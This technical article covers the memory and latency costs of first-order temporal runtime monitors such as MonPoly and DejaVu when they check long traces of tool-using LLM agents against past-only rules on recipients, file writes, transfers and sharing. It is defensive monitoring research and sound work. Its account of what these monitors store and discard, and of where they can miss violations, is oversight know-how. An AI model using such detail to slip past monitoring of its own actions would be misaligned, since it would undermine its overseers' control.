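# Keeping first-order temporal monitors within memory and latency limits over long agent sessions

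## What a first-order temporal monitor remembers during an agent session

A first-order temporal monitor is a program that reads the record of a running system step by step and reports after each step whether the system still obeys a rule. "Temporal" means that the rule can refer to earlier steps. "First-order" means that it can refer to data in those steps, such as file names or e-mail addresses, and can apply to every file or at least one recipient without listing them. Such monitors come from runtime verification, the field that studies how to check single executions of a program against a formal specification. Two monitors discussed below are MonPoly, which uses rules written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), and DejaVu, which uses rules written in quantified temporal logic (QTL), a logic that cannot refer to future steps.

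The monitored systems are agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, for instance to read a mailbox, edit a file or move money. Many of an agent's harmful actions look ordinary when each call is examined alone. An e-mail to an outside address may be part of the task or a leak, and often the only difference is where the agent found the address. To check this, a monitor must store the addresses that appeared earlier, and more keep appearing during a long session. How much it must store depends primarily on the rule being checked.

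### Events and traces

An event is one recorded step of a session, such as a tool call or a tool result, with its arguments. Examples are open(budget.xlsx) and transfer(account 17). The trace is the sequence of events so far. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's trace as its user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. The monitor reads only these, not the model's internal reasoning. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) divides an event more finely, into the tool's name, input, output and state at that moment. Its rules cannot refer to the output of a call that the model is still generating. The same limit applies to any monitor that must approve a call before the tool runs, since it can check only the pending call's arguments and the results of earlier calls.

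Monitoring tools differ in which events can share a step. Suppose a directory lookup returns 200 addresses. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a log format in which simultaneous events can share a time point, so the lookup can be logged as one step. *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs* (Havelund, Peled and Ulus) defines DejaVu's logic, which allows each event name at most once per step, so the natural way to log the same lookup is as 200 steps. Two logs of the same session can therefore differ considerably in length.

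### Rules with and without variables

Havelund, Reger and colleagues recount in *Monitoring events that carry data* that early runtime verification systems monitored event names without any data. To check the rule "no transfer before an approval", for example, a monitor needs one bit, which it sets at the first approval. It can then discard everything it has read. Logicians call such a rule propositional because each event name is either true or false at a given step.

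In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu gave a general method for monitoring propositional rules about the past. The monitor splits the rule into its parts and keeps two rows of bits, which record whether each part is true at the current event and whether it was true at the previous one. At each new event, it recomputes the current row from the smallest parts upwards, reads off the verdict, and copies the current row over the previous one. In their example, the rule is that whenever p becomes true, q has been true in the past and "r or s" has not gone from true to false since then. This rule has nine parts, so the monitor needs eighteen bits regardless of the trace's length.

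In *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, Roşu reduced the memory needed to one bit per temporal operator and showed that no monitor can do asymptotically better. His argument uses a rule that permits each of k distinct events only if that event's own condition about the past holds, where the k conditions are unrelated. Any of the events could come next, so the monitor must distinguish all 2ᵏ combinations of true and false conditions, which takes k bits.

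The same count gives a different result when the rule has arguments, as in "transfer to an account only if someone approved that account". If n account numbers have appeared so far, any subset of them may have been approved, and the next event may be a transfer to any of them. The monitor must therefore distinguish 2ⁿ situations, which takes at least n bits, and it must also recognise each account number when it reappears. Unlike k, which the rule fixed before the session began, n can keep growing during the session. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* (2018) draws the same contrast between propositional monitoring, which needs a fixed amount of memory, and first-order monitoring, where the number of data values to store may grow without bound as the trace lengthens.

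If a policy covered only three known accounts, one could avoid storing values by writing three propositional rules that each need one bit. But an agent's files and recipients are seldom all known in advance. Policy languages that are not based on temporal logic can also need to store values. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, builds its policy language on regular expressions and lets a policy bind a value at one step and compare it at a later one, because tool calls carry structured arguments and return values.

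### The operators

The rules below use three operators about the past and two quantifiers. A and B stand for conditions on an event.

| Operator | It holds at the current event if |
|---|---|
| once A | A held at some event up to now, the current one included |
| A since B | B held at some event up to now, and A has held at every later event until now |
| previous A | A held at the event immediately before |
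| for every x, A | A holds whatever value x takes |
| for some x, A | A holds for at least one value of x |

Once is a special case of since, because "once B" means the same as "true since B", whose first condition always holds. A time window can limit either operator. For example, "once within 24 hours" holds only if the earlier event's time stamp is at most 24 hours older than the current one.

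A monitor can check a rule that begins "for every file" without going through the infinitely many possible file names, because it looks only for counterexamples. MonPoly removes the outermost "for every", negates the rest of the rule, and at each step outputs the values that make the negation true. For a rule about writing to files, the only candidate at a given step is the file the agent is writing to, and if the rule fails, MonPoly outputs that file's name.

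The position of "for some" in a rule can affect what the monitor stores. In one DejaVu example, an agent may close file f only if, for some access mode m, it once opened f in mode m. The generated monitor stores pairs of file and mode for the "once" part and drops the mode only afterwards. If "for some m" were inside "once", the monitor would give the same verdicts but need to store only the file names.

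The "previous" operator matters when the event being checked also ends the permission for it. An example is the rule "close a file only if it is open". The "since" operator includes the current event, so the condition "not closed since it was opened" is already false when the file is closed, and a monitor without "previous" would flag every close. With "previous", the monitor checks whether the condition held just before the close.

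The definitions differ at the first event, which has no predecessor. Havelund, Peled and Ulus make "previous A" false there, and so does Roşu. Havelund and Roşu instead give it the value that A has at the first event, reasoning that the best guess about an unseen past is that nothing was changing. Anyone who starts a monitor partway through a session should decide how it will treat the events it missed. If it starts with an empty memory, it will flag the first write to any file that the agent opened before monitoring began.

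### The update rule for since

"A since B" refers to the whole past, yet a monitor can compute it by looking back one step. It holds now if B holds now, or if A holds now and "A since B" held at the event before. In a propositional monitor this is a single assignment to one bit: the new bit is B or (A and the old bit). In a first-order monitor the conditions contain variables, and each is true for some values and false for others. The bit gives way to a set of values, "or" becomes union, and "and" becomes intersection:

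new set = {values that satisfy B now} ∪ ({values that satisfy A now} ∩ old set)

We call the set that the monitor keeps for one temporal part of a rule that part's stored relation. The term comes from databases and also applies when there are several variables and the members are pairs or longer tuples. The set is empty before the first event.

In the notation above, the rule "write only to a file opened and not closed since" is "for every f, write(f) → (not close(f)) since open(f)", where B is "open(f)" and A is "not close(f)". The next table applies the rule to five events on two files, a and b. Its last column shows the single bit that a monitor would keep if the rule had no file names and were only "write only after an open with no close since".

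| Event | Opened now | Kept from the old set | New set | Verdict | Bit without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. open(a) | {a} | { } | {a} | holds | 1 |
| 2. open(b) | {b} | {a} | {a, b} | holds | 1 |
| 3. close(a) | { } | {b} | {b} | holds | 0 |
| 4. write(b) | { } | {b} | {b} | holds | 0 |
| 5. write(a) | { } | {b} | {b} | violated | 0 |

At event 4 the file b is in the set, so the write is allowed. The one-bit monitor flags the write to b as well, because its bit went to 0 when the agent closed a. It can also miss a violation. After open(a), close(a), open(b), its bit is 1, so it would allow a write to the closed file a.

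The set "values that satisfy A now" can be infinite. At event 3, "not close(f)" is true of every file name except a. The monitor only needs the intersection of this set with the old set, which is finite, so it can simply delete a from the old set. MonPoly requires all intermediate results to be finite, so it accepts a negated condition in front of "since" but rejects a standalone one with free variables. DejaVu can represent the infinite complement itself because it uses binary decision diagrams, a compressed way of storing sets.

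For "once", the first condition is always true, so the update reduces to new set = {values that satisfy B now} ∪ old set, and no value is ever removed. Havelund, Peled and Ulus illustrate this with their simplest rule, that an agent or program may close a file only if it opened that file earlier. To check even this rule, the monitor must store the name of every file it has seen opened.

### An illustrative session and four rules

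In this invented example, an agent runs for 48 hours and produces 100,000 events, an average of one every 1.7 seconds. The whole trace contains 20,000 distinct files, 500 distinct recipients (counting addresses in directory results as well as those the agent writes to) and 50 distinct accounts. Four rules apply.

| Rule | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Send only to a recipient once seen in the directory | for every r: send(r) → once directory(r) |
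| R2 | Write only to a file opened and not closed since | for every f: write(f) → (not close(f)) since open(f) |
| R3 | Transfer to an account only if it was approved within 24 hours | for every a: transfer(a) → once within 24 hours approve(a) |
| R4 | Share a file with a recipient only if access was granted and not revoked since | for every f and r: share(f, r) → (not revoke(f, r)) since grant(f, r) |

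All four rules are past-only, meaning that their truth at an event depends only on that event and earlier ones, so the monitor can give a verdict immediately. R1 and R3 are close to rules that Kekatos and colleagues have checked with MonPoly.

For R1, the monitor stores every address that has appeared in a directory result. It does not need to store the addresses the agent has sent to. Sending to an address does not add it to the stored relation, so a send to an address that no directory result has contained is a violation. The relation can only grow, up to 500 entries if every recipient appears in a directory result. A single lookup that returns the whole company's address book would fill it in one step, even if the agent then writes to only two people.

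Under R2, the monitor needs to store only the names of files that are currently open. These form the rule's live set, the values whose permission has started and not yet ended. For the same formula, the size of this set depends on the session. If the agent closes each file after using it, the set may hold only a handful of names at any time, even though 20,000 pass through it over the two days. If the agent never closes files, or the tool has no close operation, the set grows as it does under R1, to up to 20,000 names.

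To check R3, the monitor must store each approved account number with its approval time. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) explains that, for propositional rules, "previous" and "since" without a time limit need only the state from the step before, while an operator with a time limit also needs a set of marked time points. Suppose someone approves account 17 in hour 3 and again in hour 20, and the agent makes a transfer to it in hour 30. The first approval is 27 hours old and has expired, but the second is 10 hours old and still counts, so the monitor must replace the old time with the new one. Because the window reaches back from the present, the monitor needs only the latest approval for each account. The relation therefore needs at most 50 entries, and the monitor can delete an entry when its 24 hours are over.

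In R4, the stored relation contains file-recipient pairs. Separate lists of files and recipients would not record who has access to which file, so if Ann had been granted the budget and Ben the minutes, the monitor would wrongly allow the agent to share the budget with Ben. With 20,000 files and 500 recipients, there are ten million possible pairs. If each grant event names a single pair, the relation can hold at most 100,000 pairs, because the session has only 100,000 events. It can exceed that limit if a tool grants a whole team access to a whole folder in one call and the log lists every pair.

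### Trace length, distinct values and monitor state

It is easy to estimate memory from the wrong number. Trace length is the count of events, 100,000 in the invented session. The distinct values number 20,550, adding files, recipients and accounts. Monitor state is what the program actually holds at a given moment: all its stored relations, together with any lookup table, time stamps and events that are waiting for a verdict. (Waiting events do not arise for R1 to R4. They come with rules about the future, where MonPoly has to delay its answer until later data arrive.)

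A monitor's state can stay small even when the trace is long. An agent that reads one status file 50,000 times adds 50,000 events but only one distinct value. Chomicki's *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* (1995) describes how to check database rules that refer to past states without keeping the full history. It extends each state with auxiliary relations that hold only the historical information the rules require. MonPoly's algorithm descends from this work. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues later proved in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (2008) that, under an additional restriction, the monitor's space is at most polynomial in the amount of data appearing in the trace so far.

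The number of distinct values is a better guide to memory use than the number of events, but it can be too high or too low. R2 may need far fewer entries than there are files, as long as the agent closes them. R4 may need far more entries than there are values. If 300 recipients each have access to the same 200 files, the monitor stores 60,000 pairs for only 500 distinct values.

The state can also be large when the live set is small, because it includes more than the stored relation. The basic form of DejaVu numbers each value when it first appears in an event and keeps a list of all the values seen, so that it can recognise them later. With R2 and an agent that closes its files promptly, the set of open files might have ten members at the end of the second day, but the list would still hold all 20,000 names.

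## Estimating from the rule how large the state will become

The text of a rule and a rough idea of the session are enough to estimate how a monitor's state will grow. The monitor stores a relation for each temporal part of the rule, and how much that relation grows depends mostly on how many variables the part has and whether later events can remove what earlier events added.

### Reading the growth off a rule

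The estimate should start from the formula the monitor runs, which may differ from the one someone wrote. MonPoly simplifies every rule before monitoring starts, and if it cannot monitor the result, it tries further rewriting. Its "-check" option prints the rewritten formula and its free variables without monitoring anything. Basin and colleagues advise users to inspect this output even when MonPoly accepts the rule, because simplifying the formula usually makes monitoring faster. The estimate then takes four steps.

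1. List every "once", "since" and "previous" in the formula, including any that are nested inside others. The monitor keeps a relation for each.
2. Count the free variables of each part, meaning the variables that no "for some" or "for every" inside that part binds. The relation has one column for each of them, and sometimes another for time.
3. Find out what removes entries. A "once" without a time window removes nothing. With "not close(f)" in front of "since", closing a file removes it. For "previous", the monitor replaces the whole relation at every event.
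4. Estimate how many entries the session will add, and how many will be present at the same time.

The answer falls into one of four classes. The sizes in the table are for the invented 48-hour session.

| Growth | Form of the temporal part | Example | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No free variables | No transfer before the first approval | 1 bit |
| Live set | One free variable, and later events remove entries | R2: write only to an open file | Number of files open at the same time |
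| All distinct values | One free variable, and nothing removes entries | R1: send only to a recipient seen in the directory | 500 addresses |
| Tuples of values | Two or more free variables | R4: share only where access was granted | 100,000 pairs, if each grant names one pair |

R4 also has a live set, since revoking access removes an entry, but each entry is a pair. R3 has one variable, and its state is a live set because its time window removes entries.

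For "A since B", the columns come from B, because every free variable must take its values from B. Basin and colleagues illustrate why with "p(x, y) since q(x)". When q(a) happens, this formula is true of a together with any y, because p(x, y) only has to hold at later events. The relation would be infinite, so a monitor that stores finite tables cannot accept the formula.

A condition elsewhere in the rule can shrink a stored relation. If a rule concerns only values below 10, Basin and colleagues suggest restricting the stored relation to those values. If R1 applied only to addresses outside the company, the monitor would not need to store the internal addresses that a directory lookup returns. Anyone unsure whether a tool applies this restriction automatically can write the condition inside the "once" by hand. This is safe as long as the condition depends only on the address and cannot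 change during the session.

Rewriting can also add to the state. In the condition "write(f) and once within an hour not locked(f)", infinitely many file names satisfy "not locked(f)" at any moment, so the monitor cannot store them all. The rewriting that Basin and colleagues describe keeps only names that the agent also writes to within the following hour. That makes the relation finite, but the formula now refers to the future, so the monitor may have to wait an hour for its verdict. A monitor that must approve a tool call before it runs cannot use the rewritten formula, even though the original rule referred only to the past.

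### A rule that forces the monitor to store every value

For some rules, no storage method can prevent the state from growing. An example is "no identifier appears twice", which might stop an agent from paying the same invoice again. Written as a past-only rule, it is "for every x: pay(x) → not previous once pay(x)".

Suppose two sessions have each used n different identifiers without a repeat, and the two sets of identifiers differ. Then some identifier x is in the first set but not in the second. If the next event in both sessions is pay(x), it breaks the rule only in the first session. A monitor in the same state after both sessions would give the same verdict on this event, and one verdict would be wrong. A correct monitor therefore needs a different state for every set of n identifiers it may have seen.

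The number of bits it needs is the base-2 logarithm of the number of such sets. With 64-bit identifiers there are 2⁶⁴ possible values, and the logarithm is very close to

n × (64 − log₂ n + log₂ e)

For n = 20,000, this is 20,000 × (64 − 14.29 + 1.44) ≈ 1,023,000 bits, or 128 kB. A plain list of the identifiers would take 160 kB. The extra 32 kB record the order in which the identifiers arrived, which the rule does not depend on.

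This is small enough that a monitor could hold the state of a thousand such rules in 128 MB. If the session were a hundred times longer and used two million identifiers, the minimum would be about 11 MB. File names take more space than 64-bit numbers, but 20,000 names of 100 bytes each still take only 2 MB. For rules with a single variable, unbounded growth therefore rarely causes a memory problem within one session. It matters more for a service that monitors 10,000 sessions at once or runs for years without a restart.

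Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, use the same rule to show that "space cannot be bounded" for monitors of this kind. Most of the paper concerns messages that reach the monitor late or not at all, but they point out that the state grows even when every message arrives in order. Their logic is also weaker than MFOTL, because a variable can only take the single value that a register holds at the current event, but the state still grows.

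The counting argument assumes that any set of identifiers can occur. If a payment system numbers its invoices in increasing order, the monitor needs to store only the highest number so far, since any number that is not above it must be a repeat. Knowing how a tool assigns its identifiers can therefore keep the state at a constant size instead of letting it grow.

The same argument can help show whether a growing monitor is wasting memory. Under R4, if a tool can grant access in bulk, access may exist for any subset of the ten million file-recipient pairs at a given moment. Distinguishing these subsets takes ten million bits, or 1.25 MB, so some growth is unavoidable. But a table that lists all ten million pairs as two 64-bit numbers each takes 160 MB, which is 128 times the minimum. A compressed representation such as a binary decision diagram may save some of the extra memory.

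### The tables that MonPoly keeps

MonPoly evaluates a rule much as a database evaluates a query. At each step, every event name has a table of its arguments, with one row per occurrence. MonPoly starts with the smallest parts of the formula and computes the table for each larger part from the tables of the parts it contains. Basin and colleagues explain that it stores intermediate results as finite relations, updates them at every step and reuses them later.

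The monitor evaluates each logical connective as an operation on tables. For "and", it joins two tables by combining each row of one with each row of the other that has the same values in their shared columns. For "or", it keeps the rows of both tables. For "for some x", it deletes the column for x and merges any rows that are then identical. For "and not", it deletes the rows that match the negated part. When an agent sends an e-mail under R1, for example, the table for "send" has one row, which contains the recipient's address. MonPoly deletes this row if the stored relation contains the address, and reports any remaining row as a violation.

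Temporal operators need tables that last from one event to the next. In the algorithm of Basin and colleagues, each row for "A since B" holds a set of values and an age, the time since B was true of those values. At each event, the monitor applies the update rule for "since", giving new rows an age of 0 and increasing the ages of the others by the elapsed time. It drops rows older than the time window, then discards the previous version of the table. After the two approvals of account 17, in hours 3 and 20, the basic form of this algorithm has two rows for the account, with ages of 17 hours and 0. Basin and colleagues remove the older row when both ages are inside the window.

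Without a time limit, the ages would keep growing. Basin and colleagues therefore stop increasing an age when it reaches the window's lower limit, because all rows at least that old are equally valid. A plain "once" has a lower limit of zero, so every age stays at zero and each value has exactly one row, however often it recurs.

The monitor can discard tables for parts of the rule without a temporal operator after the current step. It still needs time to compute them and enough memory to hold them during the step, so even if its stored state is modest, its peak memory use can be much higher.

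### A polynomial upper bound

In 2008, Basin and colleagues proved a limit on how fast these tables can grow. Let n be the number of distinct values in the trace so far, together with any constants. If there is a fixed limit on how many consecutive events can share a time stamp, then after every event

total number of rows ≤ c × nᵐ

Here m is the largest number of data columns in any event or stored relation. The factor c depends on the rule, its time windows and the limit on equal time stamps, but not on the trace.

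The exponent comes from counting the possible rows. Each column can hold any of n values, so a table with m columns has at most nᵐ different rows. m is 1 for R1 to R3 and 2 for R4. The age column does not raise the exponent, because the number of possible ages depends on the time window, not on the data, and the proof includes that number in c.

The condition on time stamps is needed for rules that refer to the future. Basin and colleagues give an example with two conditions joined by "and", one looking ahead less than one time unit and the other less than two. Suppose that j events share a time stamp, that the next event comes one time unit later, and that all of them mention the same single value. When that next event arrives, the monitor can decide the shorter condition for all j events, but it must keep these results until it can decide the longer one. It therefore holds at least j tables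 for one distinct value, and since j can be any number, no function of n limits the size of the state.

An agent's log meets the condition if the clock keeps running and there is a limit on how many calls the agent can make per second. A log that records only the date might not meet it. The condition doesn't matter for past-only rules, because the proof uses it only to limit how long an event waits for later data, and no event waits under a past-only rule.

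The theorem is more useful for showing how the state grows than for deciding how much memory to buy. In the proof, c is the number of event names and stored relations, multiplied by k³, where k is at least the length of the longest past time window. With time stamps in seconds, R3's 24-hour window makes k about 86,400. Even if n counts only the 50 accounts, the bound is more than 10¹⁷ rows, but the monitor needs at most 50. For R4, the theorem allows any value in either column, which gives 20,500², or about 420 million pairs. Multiplying the number of files by the number of recipients gives a tighter limit of ten million.

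The theorem also counts rows, not bytes, so a 4,000-character file path counts as one value, just as a short account number does. The memory needed is roughly the number of rows multiplied by the size of the values in each row, plus the memory the program needs to index its tables.

Even so, a polynomial bound is much better than the known bound for some more general methods. Basin and colleagues compare it with the bound for Toman's data expiration technique, which handles a logic at least as expressive as MFOTL. That bound is a tower of exponentials whose height is the rule's quantifier depth. In their later description of MonPoly, they still treated polynomial space as a weakness. They pointed to newer monitors whose memory use is almost independent of the event rate, but those worked only for propositional rules, and it was unclear whether the approach would extend to rules with data.

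### How a formula can store pairs that the rule does not need

Two formulas can mean the same and need very different amounts of memory. Consider

once (once read(f) and once contact(r))

This is true of a file f and a recipient r if, at some event up to now, the agent had already read f and contacted r. Someone might write it by defining the bracketed condition as a separate rule and later putting another "once" around it.

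In the invented session, the relation for "once read(f)" can grow to 20,000 files, and the one for "once contact(r)" to 500 recipients. The two relations share no column, so joining them pairs every file with every recipient, giving up to 10 million pairs. The outer "once" has f and r as free variables, and nothing removes its entries, so MonPoly has to store all of these pairs if it evaluates the formula as written.

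The outer "once" is unnecessary. If the agent had already read f and contacted r at some earlier event, then both are still true of the past now. Conversely, if both are true of the past now, the current event is itself an event at which they hold. The formula is therefore equivalent to

once read(f) and once contact(r)

which stores 20,000 files and 500 recipients, or 20,500 values. At eight bytes per value, the stored relations take 164 kB, compared with 160 MB for the pairs. The longer formula also slows down individual events. When the agent contacts a new recipient late in the session, the monitor has to add a pair for each of up to 20,000 files in a single step.

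The join remains even without the outer "once". Suppose the full rule is "for every f and r: share(f, r) → once read(f) and once contact(r)". A monitor that computes the right-hand side first would still build ten million pairs at every event and then discard them. Starting with the pair in the current share event and looking up its file and recipient separately takes far less work. The rewriting procedure of Basin and colleagues achieves this by turning the violation into two cases, "share(f, r) and not once read(f)" and "share(f, r) and not once contact(r)", each of which starts from the share event. One can also split the rule by hand into one rule about files and another about recipients.

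In their description of MonPoly, Basin and colleagues give a smaller example without any temporal operator. They recommend replacing "for some x, (p(x, y) and q(z))" with "(for some x, p(x, y)) and q(z)". The second version deletes the column for x before the join, so the join combines fewer rows. Moving "for some" inside the "once" in the DejaVu rule about file access modes saves memory in the same way.

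A "once" over a single event type cannot multiply values in this way. In "once grant(f, r)", grant(f, r) is true only of the pair in the current grant event, so each event adds at most one pair, and a repeated grant adds none. The relation therefore never has more pairs than there were grant events, which is the reason for R4's limit of 100,000 pairs.

The limit fails when the condition inside the temporal operator combines values from different events. In "once (once read(f) and once contact(r))", the 10,000,000 pairs can come from only 20,500 read and contact events. The limit can also fail within a single step. If a log records 300 file reads and 200 contacts as simultaneous, "once (read(f) and contact(r))" gains 60,000 pairs from that step alone. The pattern to look for when sizing a rule is therefore an "and" that joins conditions on different variables inside a temporal operator.

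### Costs from the length of the rule and from the amount of data

Most complexity results about first-order monitoring describe how the required time or memory grows when both the rule and the trace can be of any size. Much of the difficulty comes from the rule, so the results may be less discouraging than they seem for a short rule and a long session.

In *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013) study a logic they first developed for monitoring Android apps. One of their rules forbids apps from sending text messages to numbers outside the user's contacts. In this logic, "for every" ranges only over values in the current event, so a monitor never has to try values it has not seen. The next table compares this logic with its propositional counterpart.

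| Question | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given finite trace satisfy the rule? | Time at most proportional to rule length × trace length | PSPACE-complete |
| Has the trace already settled the verdict, whatever happens next? | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Can any trace satisfy the rule? | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

A problem is PSPACE-complete if an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the input size, and if it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

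In the hardness proof for checking a given trace, the difficulty comes from the number of quantifiers in the rule. Bauer and colleagues start with a logical puzzle in which n true-or-false variables are each preceded by "for every" or "for some". They translate it into a rule with n quantifiers and a trace of one event, whose data consist of the values 0 and 1. Harder puzzles require longer rules, but the trace stays the same size, so we can learn little from the proof about long sessions. A fixed rule has a fixed number of quantifiers, so even a program that tries every combination of values takes time polynomial in the length of the trace. R1 to R4 have only one or two variables each.

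The undecidability result rules out a monitor that always reports a violation as soon as one becomes unavoidable. Bauer and colleagues therefore built a monitor that may miss some verdicts but is correct whenever it gives one. MonPoly and DejaVu avoid the problem because they only check whether the rule holds at a given event, and for a past-only rule the trace so far contains everything they need.

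In 2017, Basin and colleagues also obtained a PSPACE-completeness result for the logic and measured running times as the number of events increased. They checked four rules on artificial one-minute logs of bank transactions that they generated. One rule, for example, requires a report within three seconds of any transaction above $2,000. For all four rules, the running time grew faster than the event rate. When they converted the rules and logs to propositional form, the running time grew in proportion to the event rate, and the monitor was several orders of magnitude faster.

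They attribute this growth to busier logs containing more distinct values, which the monitor has to track. This is more convincing than their other explanation, that the growth is expected from their PSPACE result. The rules stayed the same while the logs grew, so that result alone does not explain it. The size of the increase also depends on the program. On three of the four rules, MonPoly was up to three orders of magnitude faster than their prototype, although MonPoly requires events to arrive in order and the prototype does not.

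Bauer and colleagues studied how the monitor itself grows. For each of four formulas, they generated five random traces of 100 events and compared their automaton-based monitor with one that rewrites the formula after every event. They measured their own monitor by its number of automaton states and the other by the length of the rewritten formula. Because the units differ, the curves are better evidence of how each monitor grows than of which one needs more memory.

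On one formula, the rewriting monitor grew while the automaton-based monitor stayed roughly the same size. Once a certain condition had been true, the rewriting monitor added another copy of the same requirement at every event, although one copy would have been enough. On another formula, both monitors tended to grow, because every value that appeared in a p event created an obligation that lasted until s became true of the same value. If one event contains p(1) and p(2) and the next contains p(3), p(4) and p(5), the monitor may have to store five values. These values are the rule's live set. If s never occurs, the set includes every value that has appeared in p.

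A trace of 100 events is a thousandth as long as the invented session, and random events may not resemble what an agent does. The experiment can still show that some growth comes from the monitor and some from the rule. Bauer and colleagues conclude that dependence on trace length can come from the rule itself, in which case no choice of monitor will avoid it.

For rules without this dependence, they give a bound on the size of their monitor at any moment:

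O(|σ|ᵈ × 2ˢ)

Here |σ| is the size of the current event, d is how deeply the rule's quantifiers are nested, and s is the number of the rule's subformulas, counting their negations. Of these, only |σ| depends on the data. If an event contains 200 addresses and the rule has two nested quantifiers, the monitor may need up to about 200², or 40,000, submonitors for that event. The size of each submonitor depends only on the rule, but it can grow exponentially with the rule's length, so a long rule can need a lot of memory even in a short session.

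Bauer and colleagues did not determine whether an algorithm can decide, for any given rule, if its monitor must grow with the trace. For an individual rule, one can often settle the question by hand, using the counting argument to look for a growing number of pasts that require different verdicts after the same next event.

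## Writing rules over the past, with events that end an obligation

Two versions of a rule that seem to express the same policy can require the monitor to store different amounts of data. If a rule refers to the future, the monitor has to hold events until it can reach a verdict. Every value that ever received a permission also stays in the stored relation if nothing in the rule ends that permission.

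### Checking the past without storing it

A monitor can judge a past-only rule immediately because later events can't change the result. For example, they can't change whether the agent opened budget.xlsx before writing to it. Havelund and colleagues point out that for a rule about the future, a monitor can report only that the trace has already violated the rule, has already satisfied it, or leaves it undecided.

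The monitor also doesn't need the trace to check a past-only rule, because the update rule for "since" looks back only one event. When event 100,000 of the invented session arrives, the monitor for R2 needs only that event and the set of files that were open just before it, so it could already have deleted the other 99,999 events.

This method comes from database research. Chomicki used the phrase "history-less checking" in the title of a 1992 conference paper and later set out the method in *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding*. The encoding deliberately discards information, so you can't, for example, recover the order in which the agent opened files from the set of open files. Jaroslav Pokorny noted in his review of the paper that any encoding that preserved the whole history would need arbitrarily more space.

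Because the encoding keeps only what the current rules need, the rules have to be fixed in advance. *Logical Data Expiration* (Toman, 2003) shows that if users may run arbitrary new queries on a history, a system cannot safely delete any of it. If someone adds R4 in hour 20 of a session, the monitor has no record of earlier grants and will flag shares that are allowed. Keeping the raw log on disk solves this, since the new monitor can read the log once before taking over.

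According to Toman, a system can discard a stored item if the item can no longer affect any answer, or if another stored item already gives the same answer. He argues that the second condition makes a bounded encoding possible. Suppose an agent opens the same status file 50,000 times and the rule is "write only to a file once opened". Each opening could still justify a future write, so the first condition never applies. But all the openings justify the same writes, so one entry is enough.

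Toman calls an encoding bounded if its size does not depend on the length of the history, although it may still grow with the number of distinct values. A monitor for "no identifier appears twice" is therefore bounded, even though it has to store every identifier. Conversely, a rule can be unbounded by this definition and cause no trouble in practice. Toman's example is a query about whether a has occurred more often than b. It involves only two values, but it needs a counter whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the history's length. For 100,000 events, that is 17 bits plus a sign.

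### Rules about the future and the events that wait for them

Suppose the agent must close every file within an hour of opening it:

for every f: open(f) → eventually within 1 hour close(f)

The operator "eventually within 1 hour" holds if its condition holds now or at some event at most an hour later. If a rule uses this operator to require that the agent close every file it opens, the monitor cannot tell when a file is opened whether the agent will comply. The monitor has to store the undecided event and the file's name until the agent closes the file or a later time stamp shows that the hour is over.

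| Time | Event | Files waiting for a close | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | open(a) | a | none |
| 9:20 | open(b) | a, b | none |
| 9:50 | close(a) | b | the 9:00 opening complied |
| 10:10 | open(c) | b, c | none |
| 10:40 | close(b) | c | the 9:20 opening broke the rule |

This table assumes that the monitor decides each event as early as possible. Some monitors instead wait the full hour even if the agent closes the file after a minute. *mstlo* (2026), a tool for monitoring numerical signals, can do either. In its eager mode, it gives a verdict as soon as the data determine one. In its delayed mode, it waits until the data cover the formula's "temporal depth", the furthest that the formula looks ahead. This depth determines the largest buffer the monitor may need. Nested deadlines add up, so if the agent must also archive each file within ten minutes of closing it, the depth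 is 70 minutes.

The choice of mode matters a lot in the invented session. Suppose the agent opens its 20,000 files at an even rate, about 417 an hour, and keeps each open for just under six minutes, so that about 40 are open at any time. The next table compares a monitor that holds back every event for an hour, one that holds back only the openings, and one that drops each opening once the agent closes the file.

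| Time since start | All events held for an hour | Only openings held for an hour | Openings dropped on closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 347 | 69 | 40 |
| 30 minutes | 1,042 | 208 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 2,083 | 417 | 40 |
| 48 hours | 2,083 | 417 | 40 |

With a 24-hour deadline, the first two stores would level off at 50,000 events and 10,000 openings, while the third would stay at 40.

Without a deadline, the monitor may never reach a verdict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies when a finite trace settles a rule for good. The rule "eventually, a good state is reached" is settled when that state occurs, such as when the agent closes a particular file. But no finite trace can settle the rule "the agent eventually closes every file it opens", because the agent may still close any file that is open, and may later open another and never close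 it. With a deadline, the monitor can detect a violation. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) uses a rule of this kind, in which a reaction must follow a trigger before a deadline, to show how timed monitoring differs from untimed monitoring. MonPoly accepts future operators only if they have a finite time limit.

Theoretical results also suggest that the future is harder to monitor when rules contain data. The standard method for propositional rules turns a formula about the future into an automaton with finitely many states. Toman explains that this fails with quantifiers because each time the method looks one step further ahead, a quantifier can introduce a new variable, so the number of states may be infinite. In a related paper, *Logical Data Expiration for Fixpoint Extensions of Temporal Logics*, Toman proved that when a logic lets formulas refer to themselves, its future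 half can require storage at least proportional to the length of the history, while its past half has a bounded encoding. MFOTL and QTL don't allow such formulas, so the proof doesn't show that an ordinary deadline rule must need this much storage.

A monitor that approves tool calls before they run cannot base its decision on later events, and the rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* does not let rules refer to later tool calls.

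### Turning a deadline into a check on the past

One can often replace a deadline with a past-only rule that detects when the deadline has passed. The file rule becomes "at no event is there a file that the agent opened more than an hour ago and has not closed since". As a formula:

for every f: not ((not previous close(f)) since more than 1 hour ago open(f))

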